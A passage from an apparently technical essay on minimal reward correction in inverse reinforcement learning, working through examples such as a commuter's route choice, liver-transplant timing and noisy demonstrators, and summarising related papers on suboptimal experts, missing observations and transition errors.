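If the analyst corrects days, taking 200 off the 300 days of waiting has the same L1 size as taking 200 off the 2,900 days after a later transplant. If the analyst instead corrects the quality weight of a day, which starts at 1, the first correction lowers the weight by 0.67 and the second by only 0.07, so the L1 correction falls entirely on life after a later transplant. If one quality weight covers life after any transplant, early or late, lowering it reduces the value of the early transplant more than the value of waiting,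 so only the weight of waiting can fall, to one third. This last version gives the same pattern as the result of Erkin and colleagues, and does so for any patient who has the transplant early.

Patients' attitudes to risk might also explain the behavior. In *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010) still assumed that patients care about life expectancy, but varied their attitude to risk. Of 468 patients who received a living-donor transplant between 2001 and 2008, only 61 made decisions that maximized life expectancy. Risk aversion could explain another 157 decisions, but the remaining 250 would have required patients to seek risk. Batun and colleagues concluded that risk attitudes can't fully explain the timing.

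Members of one research group at the University of Pittsburgh have thus read the same kind of gap as a mistake, as a preference about quality of life and as an attitude to risk. Minimal reward correction rules out mistakes and risk attitudes by assumption, because it requires optimal behavior and adds up expected rewards. Observing more decisions could help separate the two readings that Erkin and colleagues left open. Better care during the wait should lead patients to wait longer if they dislike living with the disease, but it should make little difference if they want to get the decision over with.

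### Information that the record omits

The commuter may also know something that the planners don't. If the radio warns her every morning about roadworks that add 10 minutes to the motorway, the coast road is faster, and she may take it without liking the sea at all. The smallest correction would still add a preference for the coast road, or a dislike of the motorway, equivalent to 5 minutes of travel.

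*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. Doctors see the blood pressure and always choose correctly. If the data leave it out, B appears better under a standard method, and doctors appear to err a quarter of the time.

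Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to look optimal. It fits one reward function to all the recorded behavior, then holds that reward fixed and adds a separate perturbation for each episode, such as one patient's hospital stay, while penalizing the L1 norm of the perturbations. This resembles minimal reward correction with the fitted reward as r0, except that every episode gets its own correction and the method assumes people choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best.

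Benac and colleagues tested this on tasks where they knew what information was missing. In a navigation task, a hidden variable told the expert whether to turn left or right. In the region where the expert had to turn, the fitted reward alone predicted 67.9 percent of the actions, and adding the perturbations raised this to 99.6 percent. The perturbations had an average size of 1.2. The size was 1.1 when one hidden variable governed two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden variables governed them. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition.

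On real records of low blood pressure in intensive care, the average perturbation size was 13.66 when the method saw only the time, 13.56 when it also saw variables with little bearing on the treatment, and 5.63 when it saw everything recorded. This is the expected pattern, since only the relevant variables should make much difference. The remaining 5.63 is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the doctors saw at the bedside. They may have acted on information missing from the records, or they may sometimes have chosen badly. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors, and they trust the doctors.

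They also had to fix the scale of the perturbation. If the hidden factor z enters the reward as φ·z, enlarging φ allows z to be arbitrarily small without changing any behavior. They therefore add the perturbations directly to the reward and hold the randomness of the doctors' choices constant across comparisons. For a minimal correction, a nominal reward in known units also fixes the scale.

### When the correction is a payment

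Suppose the city knows how the commuter feels about both roads and wants her off the motorway. It solves the same program and charges a toll that she finds as bad as 5 minutes of driving. The city's estimates don't change, as in Ahuja and Orlin's toll problem. If the city drops the toll, she goes back to the motorway, whereas if it had discovered that she likes the sea, that would still be true.

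The weights also have a different meaning in design, where they stand for the cost of changing a price. The absolute value in the norms does not suit every design problem, because it counts increases and decreases equally, while the city collects money from a toll on the motorway and pays money for a discount on the coast road.

Wu, Li and Luo (2019), in *Transforming Policy via Reward Advancement*, look for the cheapest additional rewards, such as coupons or discounted fares, that lead travelers to a chosen policy. They measure cost as the sum of the added rewards, weighted by how often travelers following the new policy collect them. Negative rewards, such as higher fares, reduce this cost, so without a limit it could be lowered indefinitely by raising all fares. They therefore set a floor under the additional long-run reward of each action. They tested the method on a simulated grid and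 on six months of public transport records from Shenzhen.

Their travelers choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run reward. Two routes with a reward of 3 each then get half the travelers each, and lowering one reward by 1 shifts the split to 73 and 27 percent. Under exact optimality, the same change would move everybody to the better route. Probabilistic choice removes the problem of ties, since a small payment has a small effect, but no finite payment makes travelers abandon a route entirely. Both models leave some freedom in the long-run rewards. Wu, Li and Luo prove that adding any function of the state to these rewards leaves the choices unchanged, and they use the floor and the cost to remove this freedom.

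The two uses can get mixed up in practice. If the commuter's employer already pays her to take the coast road and the planners don't know it, they will mistake the payment's effect on the correction for a fondness for the coast. An analyst who wants to read a correction as a preference has to include every known payment in the nominal reward first.

### Behavior in several environments

A single environment leaves many rewards possible, and watching the same behavior for longer does not reduce them. Behavior in other environments does, as long as the person's reward stays the same. The correction problem extends easily. Use one correction D for all environments and a separate value vector V_k for each environment k, with its own transition probabilities P_k, and require

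D(s,a) + r0(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ P_k(s′|s,a)·V_k(s′) − V_k(s) ≤ 0

at every pair, with equality at the pairs that the person visits in environment k. This is still a linear program under L1 and L-infinity. One can no longer compute D pair by pair from a single V, because an action that the person takes in two environments must get the same correction in both. If the processes never end, a constant reward still fits everything, so half the range of the nominal reward remains an upper limit on the L-infinity size. Each further environment only adds constraints, and the smallest correction can therefore stay the same or grow, but never shrink.

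Offering the agent a choice between h and a sure 2 shows the effect. If the agent chooses h, then h must be worth at least 2. The L1 correction can then lower h only to 2, and a further change of 1 is needed at each start, so its total rises from 4 to 5. The L-infinity correction does not change. If the agent chooses the sure 2, then h can be worth at most 2. The L1 correction does not change, and the L-infinity size rises from 2/3 to 2.

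*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how quickly such observations determine a reward. The human's reward depends on the state, and a known task reward is added to it in each environment. Two rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in every task only if they differ by a constant. The shaping term depends on where actions lead, so behavior across environments reveals shaping, which behavior in a single environment cannot. The known task rewards also fix the scale, just as the sure 2 does for h.

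An analyst who can choose the tasks can estimate the person's rewards with a simple design. In every state except one reference state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. The analyst attaches a known reward to each state and observes whether the person stays there, which shows whether the person's own reward for the state is above or below a threshold. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks bring every estimate within 0.01 of its true value, however many states there are.

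When the tasks simply arrive, there is no such guarantee, since the same task might come up every day. For this case, Amin and colleagues count how often an assistant acting for the person makes a mistake larger than ε. After each such mistake, the person demonstrates the right behavior. With d unknown rewards, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) of these mistakes. They also prove that in a more general version of the problem, some sequences of tasks can force any algorithm to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) of them. An assistant that meets only familiar tasks learns little about the reward but also makes few mistakes, because it can copy what the person did before.

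## Behavior that is noisy, mixed or suboptimal

Minimal reward correction treats every recorded action as a best choice, but people make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses every day between two options whose nominal rewards, 5 and 0, are exactly right. She takes the better option 99 percent of the time and the other by mistake 1 percent of the time, so her regret is 0.01·5 = 0.05.

Both options are observed, so they must have equal value under the corrected reward. The smallest correction is 5 in the L1 norm and 2.5 in the L-infinity norm, and these values would be the same even if she slipped only once in a million days. An analyst who started with the right rewards would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent between the options.

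Weighting each reward by its observed frequency reduces the L1 norm of the correction to 0.05, because the slip has a weight of 0.01, but the correction still raises the slip's reward by the full 5. Under the L-infinity norm with the same weights, the correction lowers the reward of the better option by 0.05 and raises that of the slip by 4.95.

The answer is also partly random. A record of 100 days has a 37 percent chance of containing no slip, in which case the smallest correction is zero. Otherwise the smallest correction has an L1 norm of 5. Over 1,000 days a slip is almost certain, so collecting more data makes the wrong answer more likely.

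### Ties forced by mixed behavior

If the behavior takes every action in every state at least occasionally, all actions must tie, so the corrected reward is flat and the smallest correction is as large as the cap. In the one-shot choice among rewards 0, 5, 4 and 1, an agent that always takes the top option needs no correction. If it takes that option 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, the smallest correction is 8 in the L1 norm and 2.5 in the L-infinity norm.

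A slip can also change the estimated reward of something the agent does deliberately. In the house and cabin example with work at 0.5, staying in the house is worth 10 and moving is worth 4.5. Suppose the agent nearly always stays but occasionally moves by accident and then works in the cabin. The correction must make both staying and moving optimal, so it has to close the gap of 5.5 between them. Lowering the reward for staying by 1 reduces the gap by 10, while raising the reward for working by 1 reduces it by 9 and raising the reward for moving by 1 reduces it by only 1. The L1 correction therefore lowers the reward for staying from 1 to 0.45.

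Pooling the records of different people has the same effect. If one commuter always takes the motorway and another always takes the coast road, their pooled record looks like that of a single commuter who is indifferent between the two roads, which describes neither of them.

A model that allows for mistakes requires a smaller correction. If people choose each option with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, a slip rate of 1 percent implies a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, so the nominal gap of 5 minutes has to shrink by only 0.4. The size of the correction depends on the unit, however. If the same gap were recorded as 300 seconds, the slips would still imply a gap of 4.6, and the correction would be about 295.

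### Charging for suboptimality

Instead of requiring the behavior to be optimal, the analyst can charge for the amount by which it is not. Call the suboptimality of the behavior under a reward the regret it would have if that reward were the nominal one. The relaxed problem minimizes

‖D‖ + k·(suboptimality under r0 + D),

where k is the price of a unit of suboptimality. By the dual program for the best return, this is the same as

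minimize ‖D‖ + k·[ (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s) − Σₛₐ d(s,a)·(r0 + D)(s,a) ]

subject to D(s,a) + g(s,a) ≤ 0 at every pair,

which is still a linear program under the L1 and L-infinity norms. The inequalities are those of the exact problem. The equalities at observed pairs are gone, and by the conservation rule the term in brackets equals Σₛₐ d(s,a)·[−D(s,a) − g(s,a)], so an observed pair that misses equality adds to the cost in proportion to its frequency.

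For small k, the best correction is none. To see this, let d′ be the occupancy measure of a nominally optimal policy, and let D be any correction. Then

regret = Σₛₐ (r0 + D)·(d′ − d) − Σₛₐ D·(d′ − d) ≤ (suboptimality under r0 + D) + ‖D‖·‖d′ − d‖*.

Multiplying by k shows that if k·‖d′ − d‖* is at most 1, the penalty for changing nothing, which is k times the regret, is no larger than the penalty for D. With unit weights, the dual norm is at most 1 in the L1 case and at most 2 in the L-infinity case. So for any process and behavior, the reward stays unchanged while k is at most 1 under L1, or at most 1/2 under L-infinity. These limits are tight, because the correction for the commuter who always takes the coast road begins as soon as k exceeds them. For the person who slips, d′ differs from d by only 0.01 on each option, so her nominal reward stays unchanged up to k = 100 under L1 and k =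 50 under L-infinity.

When k is large enough, the exact correction solves the relaxed problem. Let y be the feasible deviation that attains the maximum in the distance formula, scaled to have dual norm 1, so that its nominal gain equals the size of the exact correction. For large enough k, d + y/k has no negative entry and is an occupancy measure. Using it as d′ in the inequality above shows that no correction has a lower objective value than the exact one. With unit weights, k = 1/d_min is enough under L1 and k = 1/(2d_min) is enough under L-infinity, where d_min is the smallest positive frequency in the record. For any larger k, every solution of the relaxed problem makes the behavior exactly optimal.

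Between the two limits, the correction changes in steps. Suppose a person meets one of two forks at random each morning. She meets fork A on 90 percent of mornings and always takes an option worth 1 less than the alternative. She meets fork B on the other 10 percent, where she takes the best option nine times in ten and otherwise slips and takes one worth 5 less. The slip again has a frequency of 0.01.

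| Gaps fully closed | k under L1 | Total change | k under L-infinity | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up to 1.11 | 0 | up to 0.55 | 0 |
| Habit at fork A | 1.11 to 100 | 1 | 0.55 to 50 | 0.5 |
| Habit and slip | above 100 | 6 | above 50 | 2.5 |

Over a wide range of k, the analyst explains the habit as a preference and the slip as a mistake. (Under L-infinity, the rewards at fork B also shift by 0.5 each in the middle row, because the norm does not charge for them.)

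The steps under L1 come from a threshold at each observed pair. For a given V, raising the pair's reward by one unit adds w(s,a) to the objective and subtracts k·d(s,a), so the reward rises only if the pair's frequency d(s,a) exceeds w(s,a)/k. With unit weights, choosing k = 20 means treating anything the person does less than 5 percent of the time as a possible mistake, which is a judgment an analyst can defend. If the frequencies are used as weights, k can no longer express this judgment, because the frequency cancels and every observed pair has the same threshold of k = 1.

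The rule does not distinguish rare mistakes from choices made in rare situations. If the person met fork B on 1 percent of mornings and took the worse option every time, that option's frequency would again be 0.01, and the relaxed problem would treat a consistent choice as a slip. The analyst can avoid this by penalizing the gap at each observed pair in proportion to π(a|s), the probability of the action given the state. A reward then rises only if the person takes the action in more than a fraction w(s,a)/k of her visits to the state.

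Squaring the size of the correction removes the lower threshold. If the problem minimizes Σₛₐ D(s,a)² plus k times the suboptimality, the first small change costs almost nothing, so some reward changes for every positive k unless the behavior was already optimal. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s,a) = (k/2)·(d(s,a) − d′(s,a)),

where d′ is the occupancy measure of some optimal policy under the corrected reward. For the person who slips, the two rewards move toward each other by 0.005·k each, and they meet at k = 500. At k = 10 each moves by only 0.05. The nominal reward is never left exactly alone, but a rare slip has little effect on it.

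### A test with a prior cost

Junca and Leiva study this squared version with costs instead of rewards. They minimize α·‖c − ĉ‖² plus the expert's suboptimality, where ĉ is the prior cost and α corresponds to 1/k. They prove that the solution also gives an "apprentice" policy that is optimal for the learned cost.

They motivate the relaxation by claiming that the exact problem is infeasible for a suboptimal expert, but the zero cost is always feasible because it makes every policy optimal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, point out that their own set of compatible rewards is never empty for the same reason. The claim does hold for some other linear programs. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* shows that, when the feasible region has full dimension, no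 nonzero cost makes an interior point optimal. Occupancy measures must satisfy the conservation rule, so their feasible region does not have full dimension and nonzero flat costs always fit. The difficulty with the exact problem is that its answer may be one of these uninformative costs.

Junca and Leiva solve the relaxed problem as a game in which one player adjusts the costs and the value vector to minimize the objective, and the other adjusts the apprentice's frequencies to maximize it. Each step samples one state-action pair from the expert, one from the current apprentice and one uniformly, along with the transitions that follow them. The cost of a pair falls when the expert visits it and rises when the apprentice does, while the prior pulls it back toward ĉ. The algorithm, stochastic mirror descent, returns the average of all steps. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy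 grows with the square of α, the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions.

Junca and Leiva's first test is a shop that holds up to 15 units of a product and reorders before each period's random demand, which averages 10. Three numbers determine all 136 costs: the order cost, the holding cost and the sale price. The expert's policy is optimal for the wrong numbers, which include a holding cost so high that it keeps too little stock. With α = 0.1, they averaged 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, then fitted the three numbers to the learned costs by least squares.

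| | Order cost | Holding cost | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Prior | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Expert acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |

Most of this result came from the prior. The absolute errors sum to 3.5 for the prior and 3.1 for the recovered values. The order cost moved toward its true value but away from the value the expert acted on. The holding cost moved away from its true value and toward the expert's, and the sale price hardly moved.

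An extra unit of stock is worth buying if the sale price times the chance of selling it, plus the discounted order cost it saves if it is left over, exceeds the order cost plus the holding cost. With Poisson demand, it is worth stocking up to 12 units under both the prior and the recovered values of the three numbers, and up to 7 under the values the expert acted on. Junca and Leiva report that the true optimum is 14 and that the learned policy matches it except at the five highest stock levels. The recovered values don't explain that match, so it must come from details of the 136 learned costs that the fit to three numbers smooths out, or from the approximation in the algorithm.

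In one test with an optimal expert and random errors of up to 100 percent in the prior, the learned costs moved further from the truth as the errors grew. In another, with the suboptimal expert and the true costs as the prior, the learned costs approached the truth as α increased, which was inevitable because a large α returns the prior. More informatively, the learned policy had a lower true cost than the expert at every α tested, including very small ones.

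The second environment is a grid with obstacles, goals and a wind that alters 20 percent of moves. Junca and Leiva produced a suboptimal expert by stopping a linear programming solver early. The prior gave the correct cost for a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and zero everywhere else. Raising α made the learned costs sparser and marked the main obstacles more accurately, but too large an α erased obstacles that the prior had left out. At α = 0.001 and 0.005, the prior improved the cost estimates but left the apprentice's policy close to the one learned without a prior, so one could not have chosen α by checking how well the policy imitated the expert. Junca and Leiva leave a rule for choosing α to future work.

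### Correcting the record instead

When the data and the model disagree, the analyst can also adjust the data. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* looks for the smallest change to the observed decision that makes it optimal for some nonzero cost. The solution is to move the observation to the nearest face of the feasible region and take the direction perpendicular to that face as the cost.

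For the person who slips, the nearest face is the one where the slip has frequency zero, and reaching it changes each frequency by only 0.01. Her behavior in the cleaned record is optimal under the nominal reward, so no correction is necessary. This method's measure of fit runs from 0 to 1, like the R² of a regression, and never decreases when decision variables are added, so a good score may reflect the size of the model.

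### Declaring how suboptimal the behavior is

In a third approach, the analyst sets a limit ε on the suboptimality instead of a penalty k per unit of it, and minimizes ‖D‖ subject to that limit. For the person who slips, no correction is needed if ε is 0.05 or more. At ε = 0.02 a gap of 2 can remain, so the correction has an L1 norm of 3 and an L-infinity norm of 1.5. The correction grows steadily as ε falls, whereas under the penalty its L1 norm jumps from 0 to 5 as k rises.

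Kim and colleagues use such a bound to describe every reward compatible with the recorded paths, without needing a nominal reward. Because linear constraints define this set of rewards, the analyst can search it for a reward with some further property, and can add constraints from people's comparisons between pairs of paths. To avoid flat rewards, they choose the reward under which the expert most outperforms a policy that acts at random.

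The experiments used random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 2 actions, whose true rewards were 1.0 and 0.9. Over 200 runs at each sample size, the proposed method generally recovered the optimal behavior more accurately than a maximum likelihood method, which fits a model of how the expert chooses. A tighter bound on the suboptimality worked better than a looser one, and adding comparisons between paths improved the results further.

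*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends the approach to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each has a declared bound on suboptimality, and a reward stays in the set only if it respects every bound. A single value vector serves for all the demonstrators, because the best achievable return depends on the reward and not on who is acting. The same constraints work with a nominal reward. Writing dᵢ and εᵢ for the frequencies and the bound of demonstrator i, the smallest correction must satisfy

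(1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s) − Σₛₐ dᵢ(s,a)·(r0 + D)(s,a) ≤ εᵢ for every i,

together with D(s,a) + g(s,a) ≤ 0 at every pair.

Keeping people separate in this way avoids the ties that pooling forces. Suppose one person always takes an option worth 5 and another always takes one worth 0. If the analyst declares that the second person loses at most 5, no correction is needed. If the declared bound is 2, the smallest correction has an L1 norm of 3. But if the second person really does lose 5, a bound of 2 excludes the true reward. The theory rules this out by assuming that no declared bound excludes a reward in the target set.

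Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new bound is smaller than p/n, where p is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that go to previously unvisited pairs and n is the number of pairs already visited. If 50 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 20 percent of the time on new ones, the bound must be below 0.004 to meet this condition. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards in this framework sum to one over all pairs, so a typical reward is also small.

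Two theorems give conditions under which the set comes close to the rewards that fit an optimal person. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally. The second instead requires that, for every wrong reward, some demonstrator has a declared bound that is almost exactly right and would look more suboptimal under that reward than the bound allows. Several people who are each good at one thing can therefore reveal the rewards together.

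The experiments fit the second theorem. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. The method again chose the reward with the largest lead over a baseline policy. The suboptimality of truly optimal behavior under this reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the probability of a person following a path grows exponentially with the path's reward, this figure stayed near 0.55. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the previous one, so that the twentieth was optimal, the suboptimality fell to 0.002 with the new method and to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

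A second experiment trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each operate one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum entropy version did so 32 percent of the time on average, worse than chance, because it rewarded what the demonstrators did most often, including their errors.

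The paper acknowledges that the bounds are hard to choose in practice. In the grid, every demonstrator had the same bound of 0.1. When the right values are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. A bound chosen that way is a tuning parameter like k, so the analyst can't treat it as a fact about the demonstrator.

### Errors in the estimated transitions

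Behavior can also look suboptimal because the analyst is wrong about where actions lead. Suppose a hiker can take a safe path worth 97 or a shortcut to a hut worth 100. The shortcut fails 4 percent of the time, leaving the hiker with nothing, so it is worth 96 and the hiker rightly takes the safe path. An analyst who puts the risk of failure at 1 percent values the shortcut at 99. The smallest correction then adds a liking for the safe path, or a dislike of the shortcut, worth 2, which the hiker does not have.

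If the estimated transitions for a state-action pair (s,a) put a share η of the probability on the wrong next states, the pair's residual changes by at most γ·η times the range of V. Adjusting D(s,a) by the same amount in the opposite direction restores the test for optimality. With unit weights, the L-infinity size of the smallest correction therefore changes by at most the largest such error over all pairs, and the L1 size by at most their sum. Here V is the value vector from the solution under the true or the estimated transitions, whichever gives the smaller correction.

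These errors grow with the horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can differ by as much as 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Assigning one percentage point of probability to the wrong next state can then shift a reward by 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.99, almost the whole range of the rewards, at γ = 0.99. Estimating a failure rate of 4 percent with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 400 trips along the shortcut, and the data contain none because this hiker never takes it.

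An analyst can allow for these errors by loosening the constraints. Kim and colleagues let the estimated conservation rule fail by an amount that shrinks with the number of recorded paths, so that sampling errors do not exclude the true behavior. They prove that, with high probability, every reward in their set makes the expert nearly optimal compared with policies that visit each recorded pair at most B times as often as the expert does. One part of the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many paths. Another part, (1+B)·γᴴ, depends on the length H of the paths and not on their number. In their experiments γ was 0.95 and H was 20, so if B is at least 1, this part is at least about 0.72 on a scale where returns lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee is therefore very weak in the setting they tested, and the evidence for the method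 there comes from the experiment itself.

A simple way to check a minimal correction is to solve the problem again under several transition tables consistent with the data. The hiker's inferred preference for the safe path disappears once the assumed risk of failure reaches 3 percent.
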